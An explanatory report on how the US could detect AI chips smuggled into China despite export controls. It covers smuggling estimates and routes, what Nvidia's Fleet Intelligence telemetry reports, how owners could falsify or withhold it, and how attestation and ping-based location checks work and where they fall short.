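# Enforcing AI chip export controls against users who falsify chip telemetry

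## Background: AI chip export controls and why exported chips are monitored

Export controls are laws that limit which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. Smugglers have still moved large numbers of them into China, which has led lawmakers and researchers to ask how anyone could know where a chip is once it is abroad.

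Exported chips could be monitored through telemetry, which is data that a chip or its host computer reports about itself, such as its identity, location, health and activity. A user who has moved chips somewhere forbidden has a reason to tamper with that data, and usually runs the computers that produce it. Telemetry is falsified when someone alters, substitutes or withholds it in order to mislead, but not when it goes missing through a fault.

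### What the controls cover

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the chip controls are amendments to those regulations. BIS released the first on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule a year later. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that the 2023 changes blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

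Since then, the rules have been both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them for certain chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. Officials now review licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and the receiving company must screen out unauthorised remote users.

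In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, because renting had been a legal way around the ban on buying.

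A licence covers a particular transaction. The exporter tells BIS where the chips will go, who will operate them and what for, and the licence permits only that combination. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) similarly groups verification methods by whether they check location, user or use. The distinction matters because a chip can be at its approved location while its owner rents it to a prohibited customer. Diversion is the general term for moving a controlled chip to a location, user or use that its export authorization does not allow.

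Many of the chips now under suspicion were shipped without a licence, which was lawful on paper. Before last month's rule, a seller could ship to a Singapore company without one if the company was not headquartered in China. For an export from the United States, BIS would have an electronic filing with the quantity and the parties, but no licence application in which the buyer had committed to a site and a purpose.

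### How sellers lose sight of a chip

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, has its chips manufactured outside the United States. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo then build them into servers. Some end users (the organisations that finally operate the chips) buy directly from Nvidia or the server maker. Otherwise, the servers go to distributors. Distribution is fairly concentrated, and Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main firms. Distributors seldom sell to end users. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and attempts to trace the chips tend to fail at this stage.

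In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise sees an opportunity for smugglers in every one of these transactions. Foreign manufacture makes smuggling harder to stop, because a chip that never enters the United States is harder for American police to notice or seize.

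The law gives sellers only a limited reason to track chips after a resale. The EAR continue to bind whoever holds the chip, including foreign resellers, but Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods (Avellar and Grunewald). Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a company may not deliberately avoid finding out, but a seller who sees no warning signs has no general duty to follow the goods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

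Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia grew by selling to anyone and never needed to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening along a supply chain that was "complicated and vast".

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider at the centre of that hearing, shows how badly visibility into exported chips can fail. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, which suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed was on paper a Singaporean business. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang testified that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was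 diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew or how many chips went where.

### How many chips are smuggled

CSET cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 466,000 in *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate. The group prefers to measure computing power, because one newer chip does the work of several older ones. By that measure, its median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

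The researchers combined two estimates to reach this number. The first was based on diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, about 157,000 chips in all. The researchers discounted these for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate was based on resale in China's grey market. The researchers multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year and allowed for deals that bypass vendors, which gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final figure gives more weight to the diversion estimate.

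| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their closeness is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. The ranges reflect current knowledge better than the medians do.

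Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the true rate is 10% as they would if it were 80%.

Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the alleged computing power, and neither allegation had been tried in court when Epoch AI counted it. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on the roughly 50,000 chips left unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

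Customs records provide a check that does not rely on the same cases. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but it is about the size one would expect if the larger estimates were right.

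### The routes into China

The clearest recent account of how the chips travel comes from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Its *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

Some chips go to Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defence industry. Between July 2025 and January 2026 these institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies with no credentials for the trade.

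Other chips pass through neighbouring countries. Kondi found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. In Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the verification study, said that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them on, and the shell company then disappears.

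The remaining route is through ownership. Kondi again cites Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ownership structure is complicated, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Kondi could document only about $15 million worth of chips on the university and transshipment routes, compared with $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total because they include only chips that public documents explicitly name. The findings are useful because they show how the trade works, and intermediaries are the recurring weak point. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) therefore calls for stronger and more consistent verification of these firms.

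### What telemetry could add

BIS has so far found its cases by older methods. Feldgoise lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies, and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right recipient. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected server shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

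The indictments show that these methods work, but most of the methods cover only a sale or a single visit. Export filings show how much a buyer has received over the years, but not what is in the building today. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

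Telemetry could fill some of that gap because it comes from the machine itself and can continue after the chip has changed hands several times. A chip that responds from the wrong region, or stops responding, gives investigators a lead. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that checking location would generate such leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the shortcomings of these systems have received too little attention.

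How much telemetry would help depends on the route. A server that a smuggler reships from Malaysia should either report an unexpected location or stop reporting. A chip in a Chinese university may never report at all, which is a warning sign only if someone has a record of the chip and expects reports from it. Hidden ownership is harder still to detect, because if a disguised Chinese company runs its chips in the Malaysian data centre where they belong, every location reading will be accurate and none will reveal the breach. Telemetry also reveals little about chips in a crate or a warehouse, since a chip must be running and connected to report.

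### Whether any law requires it yet

As of 8 December 2026, no published US rule requires exported AI chips to report telemetry, and no other government appears to require it. Avellar and Grunewald call location checks based on signal delay "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses them to verify export controls. The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule concern licensing and chip manufacture. BIS can attach conditions to individual licences without publishing them, so it may require telemetry from particular buyers.

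The nearest public equivalent to a chip telemetry requirement applies to companies. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A person compiles these reports, so they are not telemetry, but they provide some of the same information.

This may change soon. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it. Even if a tracking law passes, it might not require telemetry. The Chip Security Act, one of the measures under negotiation for the defence bill, would as drafted accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia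 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

There is also no known public case of anyone facing charges for falsifying chip telemetry. Epoch AI tabulated twelve alleged diversions in April 2026 and described none of them as involving false telemetry, though on its own this is weak evidence because the table records quantities more than methods. The lack of cases is unsurprising while no public rule requires anyone to send the data. People have allegedly lied about chips in other ways. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of showing inspectors dummy servers with relabelled serial numbers. Anyone predicting how BIS or a court would treat a false reading has to reason from cases like that one.

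## What chips report, and where a report can become false

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software for its AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), is the closest thing to a working reporting system for exported chips. Nvidia designed it to help data-centre operators spot overheating, faults and idle machines, and announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

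Nvidia, not BIS, imposes this requirement, and it addresses only part of the smuggling problem. It would presumably have applied to Megaspeed, as a Singapore cloud provider, but it might not apply to a shell company that imports servers into Malaysia and then disappears. Nvidia says the software now covers over 100,000 GPUs, far fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

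### The path of a report

A report starts in the chip, where sensors measure temperature, power draw and how busy the processor is. The chip also holds a secret key and firmware, the low-level software that Nvidia writes for it. On recent models, as Nvidia explained when it released the service, the chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The owner has less control over this signed evidence than over anything else in the report, because they can stop the chip from sending it but cannot forge it while the key stays secret.

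The readings then pass through the host computer. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide traces them from the GPU through its driver and two layers of monitoring software to the "agent", a small program that packages the data and sends it out. The agent adds details of the computer, such as its processor, disks, network connections and identification number. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what data it sends. But the customer has administrator rights over the computer, and so can in principle change what its software reports. Nvidia describes a chip signature only on the integrity evidence, and mentions none on the temperature, power or activity readings.

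The data-centre operator, which may not own the machines, decides which ones to enrol and whether they can reach the internet. Nvidia offers the service to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so any of the three could be reporting.

The signed evidence then goes to Nvidia's own server, which the customer cannot alter. The server compares the evidence with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. Customers see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes no equivalent access for the company that sold the chips or for a government agency. Customers can also choose how long the service keeps the data, with a default of 365 days, so an investigator who arrives late may find little of the record left.

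After that, the path is less settled. The exporter is often a server maker or a distributor, and the user guide does not provide for it to receive a copy of the data. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could periodically ask exporters or end users to start a location check. Either could then delay the process. Sellers may cooperate while a licence is at stake. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would promise to use the software if that helped it get approval. It is harder to predict what a seller would do if a report later cast doubt on a good customer.

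BIS receives the report last, so it depends on everyone who handles it earlier. Nvidia describes customers as doing the verifying, and the inventory report they can download is an ordinary spreadsheet file. BIS would have better evidence if it received the same record directly from Nvidia's server. It would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting, such as the central registry of serial numbers and owners that Avellar and Grunewald propose. Without such a list, BIS could check the chips that report but would not notice the ones that never did.

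### What the customer can switch off

The customer can switch off most of this reporting. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the agent by default sends health data every minute, an inventory every hour and signed evidence once a day. The customer can lengthen those intervals, leave out categories of data (performance readings, events, machine details, health checks), and disable the inventory or the signed evidence. Nvidia's *Usage* guide also describes how to "unenroll" a machine, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrols the machine again.

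Customers can have innocent reasons to limit what a maintenance tool reports. They retire machines, and some will not want an outside firm to hold a minute-by-minute record of their activity. But these options become a problem when the same tool has to produce evidence for BIS, because a customer could install Fleet Intelligence and still send almost nothing. Nvidia's new requirement will therefore accomplish little unless it also specifies which data customers must send and how often. If signed evidence has arrived every day for months and then stops, though, Nvidia's server has a record of when it stopped.

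Nvidia says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, and that the software cannot change how a GPU operates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that Nvidia could not switch off a GPU it discovered in China, but could probably use the software's data to work out how the GPU got there.

### Which chip, where, whose, and doing what

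A report used for export enforcement may contain four claims: which chip is reporting, where it is, who operates it, and what it is computing. Some of these claims are based on measurements and others on what the customer typed in, and a dashboard can show both side by side.

The chip's identity is the best-supported part of the report. When a chip signs its evidence, Nvidia's server can confirm that the evidence came from a genuine Nvidia GPU. Fleet Intelligence offers this check only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200 that BIS may now license for China, but for those chips it relies on the host computer to report what is installed. This limitation seems to come more from the service than from the hardware, since Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have already built a rudimentary location check for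 the H100, another Hopper chip, using its ability to identify itself.

It is less clear how a chip's location is determined. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, cites an Nvidia official who said the software would time the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, locating it about as accurately as other internet services can. Nvidia's user documentation describes a weaker method, in which each machine belongs to a "compute zone" that the customer names and that can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, a machine appears as "Unassigned" if the customer gives no name. The installation, configuration and user guides do not mention a measured location. Nvidia may be timing replies without documenting it, or it may plan to add the feature for audits. Until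 Nvidia explains, it is prudent to treat the location in a Fleet Intelligence report as declared by the customer.

The operator also declares its own identity. A machine joins the service with a token issued by a customer account. The token links the machine to that account but does not establish who owns the company behind it. A Singapore subsidiary with a hidden Chinese parent would look the same on the dashboard as an independent Singapore firm. Avellar and Grunewald propose searching corporate filings for hidden owners before the sale, but they acknowledge that such checks cannot monitor a customer afterwards.

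The software measures how heavily a chip is used, but not what it is computing. High utilisation and power draw are as consistent with rendering backgrounds for a film as with training a military model. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which should reassure customers about privacy but doesn't help establish end use. Avellar and Grunewald propose two methods for checking end use, both of which rely on business records. One compares the declared use with the customer's line of business, and the other audits how much computing power a cloud provider has allocated to each client.

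Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, called the oversight of chips after shipment "kind of an honor-based system". Fleet Intelligence no longer relies on the customer's word for the identity of newer chips, but it still largely does for a chip's location, operator and use, with the information shown on a dashboard instead of a form.

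### Kinds of false report

Stopping a chip's reports is the simplest way to mislead investigators. It is also the hardest to interpret, because chips in legitimate use often stop reporting too. Networks fail, tokens expire, monitoring software crashes, and chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If the same rate held across the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, about 450 would fail each year, and an investigator could infer little from any one of them. Hardware failure could not explain a gap as large as the one reported at Megaspeed. Timing also helps distinguish diversion from failure, because chips tend to fail one at a time, while a diverted shipment would stop reporting all at once. A data centre that lost its connection would too, but its chips should start reporting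 again.

Altered data is a report that arrives with a changed reading or, more simply, a changed declared field such as the site name. In Fleet Intelligence, a machine keeps its old compute zone until someone enters a new one, so a company that moves servers between two permitted sites and forgets to update the label will send false reports without falsifying anything. It is falsification only if someone left the label unchanged in order to mislead. The data will look the same in both cases, so evidence of intent will have to come from elsewhere, such as shipping papers, messages or the behaviour of staff.

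A report may also come from the wrong machine. A chip that stayed where it should, or software imitating one, could send reports in place of a chip that has been moved. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case would be a physical version of this. Signed evidence is meant largely to prevent such substitution, and Fleet Intelligence provides that protection for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for Hopper.

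The remaining kind of misleading report is accurate. A genuine chip in the right building sends correct readings while working for a customer who is not allowed to use it. This is not falsified telemetry, because nobody has altered, substituted or withheld any. Any lie would be in what the operator told the exporter or BIS about its customers. An enforcement system that looked only for tampering would not detect this use.

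### Permitted location, prohibited user

Renting makes this kind of violation practical because a company in China can train a model over the internet on chips it does not possess, as long as a provider is willing to rent them out. BIS (2026) issued its November rule on remote access to prevent this.

The rule depends on facts that a chip cannot measure. It applies when the exporter knows that the data centre will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in restricted countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. To apply the threshold, BIS would need to know where each customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is and how much of the capacity it uses. If a firm in Shenzhen were using 800 of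 5,000 busy chips in Johor, telemetry could show only that all 5,000 were busy.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A location check cannot detect such networking because it treats each building separately. The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre might serve only Malaysian banks when the chips arrive and a Chinese AI company two years later, and its location reports would be identical throughout. A data centre can also come to need a licence without changing its use, since those that already served such customers before the rule have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one if they want to continue.

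In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer (2025) used this problem to argue against location tracking altogether. He pointed out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. He would rather have the government monitor who acquires chips and how they use them. Location cannot distinguish his two cases, but his conclusion is too strong. Much of the alleged smuggling involves servers that physically left the country where they were supposed to be, which a reliable location check would help detect. By Avellar and Grunewald's lower standard, a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even though some people will still get around it.

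Better location checks would also make renting more attractive to anyone who can't buy chips. If moving a server to China becomes risky, the obvious alternative is to leave it in Malaysia and use it remotely. The evidence would then be in contracts, invoices and the cloud provider's records of who used which machines. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of how machines are allocated as only "medium" in effectiveness. The operator keeps most of those records itself, so an operator willing to hide a customer from BIS controls much of the evidence that would reveal that customer.

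## Technical checks: proving which chip answered and how far away it is

An operator who wants to mislead BIS may control the host computer, the site labels and most of the business records. Copying the secret key inside a chip is much harder, and nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. Two technical checks rely on these constraints, though neither identifies the customer. Attestation uses the key to establish which chip is answering. Ping-based location verification uses the signal's travel time to set an upper limit on how far away that chip can be.

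### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. It depends on two linked numbers, a secret key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may hold. The chip signs messages with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own secret key, and Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
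2. Later, a verifier such as Nvidia's server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that the verifier has not used before.
3. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurements together with the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then traces the certificate back to Nvidia's root certificate, from which all the others derive.
5. The verifier checks that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate and compares the firmware measurements with the values Nvidia expects.

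Because the challenge is new each time, a recorded answer can't be reused. Revocation lets Nvidia stop trusting a chip whose key has leaked, but only once Nvidia knows about the leak. The firmware measurements are hashes, short digital summaries that change if anyone alters the software. *Confidential compute attestation overview*, a guide from the cloud provider io.net, lists 64 of them for the driver firmware and 64 for the code that starts the card.

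Hopper chips already support attestation, although Fleet Intelligence does not use it for them. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers a whole H100 server at once, including the switches that connect its GPUs.

The process relies heavily on Nvidia. Intel offers a verification service that can examine GPU evidence without sending it to Nvidia, but Intel still depends on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of H100 attestation on Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS, also used Intel's and Nvidia's services. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the design is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. BIS would therefore be asking the company that sells the chips which of them are genuine. Nvidia is more likely to be slow to discover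 a leaked key than to certify fakes, which it has little reason to do.

A valid signature proves that a genuine chip running approved firmware has just responded. The chip could sign equally well in Shenzhen or Singapore, so the signature can't be used to locate it.

The signature also no longer proves which chip answered if someone else has the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract it, because Nvidia did not design these features to withstand advanced physical attacks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Each chip also has a different key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be worthwhile for a government that wants a few chips, but hiding a data centre this way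 would be slow.

### From reply time to distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how to locate AI chips by timing their replies. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, exchanges a short message with the chip and measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, at most half of that time was available for each direction:

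maximum distance = (*t* ÷ 2) × 200 km = 100*t* km

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 3 ms, the chip must be within about 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 ms to reply by fibre.

A user might have a link faster than fibre, such as radio or laser. A stricter test therefore assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which makes the maximum distance 150*t* km. The 3 ms reply then places the chip within 450 km. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least about 17 ms, so no equipment there could have replied in 3 ms.

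A 3 ms reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore. Even the smaller circle includes Johor, across the border in Malaysia, and the larger one includes Kuala Lumpur. If a licence names a particular building, the reply is consistent with the chip being there but cannot confirm it.

The stricter test also fails many honest owners. IAPS took real network measurements between Tokyo and Osaka, where a message takes 4.665 ms one way on average. The fibre rule places a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. The vacuum rule places it within about 1,400 km, a circle that includes part of north-eastern China, so its owner cannot prove that it is outside China. IAPS expects the vacuum rule to produce such failures quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases, based on experiments with other real measurements.

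### Why a slow reply proves little

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average delay of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the delay between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the fibre rule, a reply that takes 356 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

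A user can also add delay on purpose, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far from the landmark, though a fast reply does prove that it is near. In IAPS's second example, a signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 ms to reach Osaka, which puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. All of Japan is also within that distance, so the measurement cannot prove that anyone has moved the chip to China.

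For the same reason, a landmark inside China would be of limited use. A quick answer could reveal that a chip is in China, but a slow answer would not rule that out. A landmark near the approved site is more useful, since a quick answer there confirms that the chip is where it should be.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that when a chip's reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country, regulators should treat the chip as though it might be there. This removes the benefit of adding delay. It also puts the burden on the owner, who may just have a poor connection, so a slow reply should lead to questions before any penalty.

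Replies that arrive too quickly are more worrying, because an unusually direct private line can make a chip appear closer than it would over the public internet. The vacuum rule still holds, and so does the fibre rule if the line is ordinary fibre. The risk is greater for systems that estimate typical internet delays to get smaller circles.

A later proposal with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics to describe such a system. Each landmark sends about 20 messages in a row and keeps only the shortest reply time, because congestion can only lengthen a reply. The landmarks also time messages to one another. Because their positions are known, these times show how far a signal usually travels in a given time, and the system sets its limit so that about 95% of past measurements fall within it. This makes the circles smaller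 than under the vacuum rule, but they are now estimates that will sometimes be wrong, whereas the vacuum rule gives a physical limit. An investigator would need to know whether a report contains an estimate or a physical limit.

### Tying the time to the chip

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby only if the chip itself sent it. If a landmark timed an ordinary ping and collected the chip's signature separately, a computer in Singapore could answer the ping quickly while the chip signed in Shenzhen, and both records would look correct.

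The solution is to time the signature itself. The landmark starts its clock when it sends a fresh challenge and stops it when the signed answer arrives. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the challenge has to travel there and the signature has to travel back, which adds at least 26 ms by fibre. A computer left in Singapore cannot sign the challenge in the chip's place because it does not have the key.

GPUs generally do not run internet connections, so the host computer's main processor has to handle the exchange. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore requires that the processor only pass on messages the GPU has signed, and never hold the GPU's credentials. The user can still control the processor, but tampering with it should at most delay or block the reply.

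Signing takes time too, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius under the fibre rule. A landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it were known that no chip could sign faster. Otherwise a user could speed up signing and keep the chip farther away than the result indicates.

### More landmarks and a register of chips

Landmarks need to be close together where permitted and forbidden places are close to each other. IAPS notes that Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, and Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China. According to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a chip 385 km from China's border, with North Korea in between, would have to reply within 3.85 ms by the fibre rule or 2.56 ms by the vacuum rule. On an ordinary connection, only a nearby landmark is likely to receive a reply that quickly.

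Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how much the density of landmarks matters. They first timed a rented machine in Sofia against 30 distant landmarks. The smallest circle the timings gave had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine false locations on other continents but not Reykjavik.

They then used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world, and had 169 of them time replies from a rented machine. One reported an impossibly short time, probably because its registered position was wrong, and they discarded it. The others placed a machine with an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its declared data centre. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which alone puts the machine within 79 km. For an older V100, where the closest reliable device was farther away, the error was 270 km. In both runs,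 the timings ruled out all 11 false locations. This is good evidence that timing can identify the right part of the world, though telling Singapore from Johor would be much harder.

The number of landmarks a worldwide system would need depends on what it has to do. IAPS thinks several dozen would be enough to check that chips are not in restricted countries. A few each could cover Africa, the Americas, Australia and Western Europe, while East Asia might need one for each major city. AI Frontiers cites research that achieved good accuracy globally with fewer than 500 landmarks. Studies cited in the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* reached a precision of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

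An attacker who took over some of the landmarks could falsify their timings. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km, much less than the distance from Singapore to China. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani et al., 2024) presents a way of combining measurements that tolerates some dishonest landmarks, which is another reason to use more landmarks than geography alone requires.

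The central register of chips that Avellar and Grunewald propose would also make each location reading more useful. A reply from somewhere near Singapore is reassuring if the chip's owner registered it there, but suspicious if the owner registered it in Canada. A register also limits what a smuggler can do by adding delay. Widening the circle by a few hundred kilometres may hide a chip that is just over a border, but hiding that a chip registered in Canada is in China would take a delay large enough to attract attention.

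Owners could use the same register to report a sale or retirement before a chip stops answering. IAPS adds that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean someone has moved it, even when the new circle still includes the approved site. Data centres sometimes change their connections, which can also alter the delay, so a sudden change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

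### Prototypes and costs

A small team has already tested the method on Nvidia's H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. The foundation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) for ping-based methods in general, not for this prototype. Nvidia planned to offer its own location feature first on Blackwell chips and was exploring options for older ones, according to TechInformed.

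The prototype does not show how often the check would fail across thousands of data centres, or how well it would withstand a user trying to defeat it. Industry groups want proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. Both sides have a point, and a trial in one or two countries with many suspicious shipments would answer most of the open questions without requiring a worldwide system first.

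Some data centres have no internet connection, and others have firewalls that block the landmarks' messages. Their owners would have to allow a network connection for the checks or use one of the bill's alternatives, such as an inspection.

The method needs no new hardware, and Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, did not think the firmware update would be much work for Nvidia. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that an update could also locate chips that have already left the country. That would help with honest owners, but a smuggler would have little reason to install the update.

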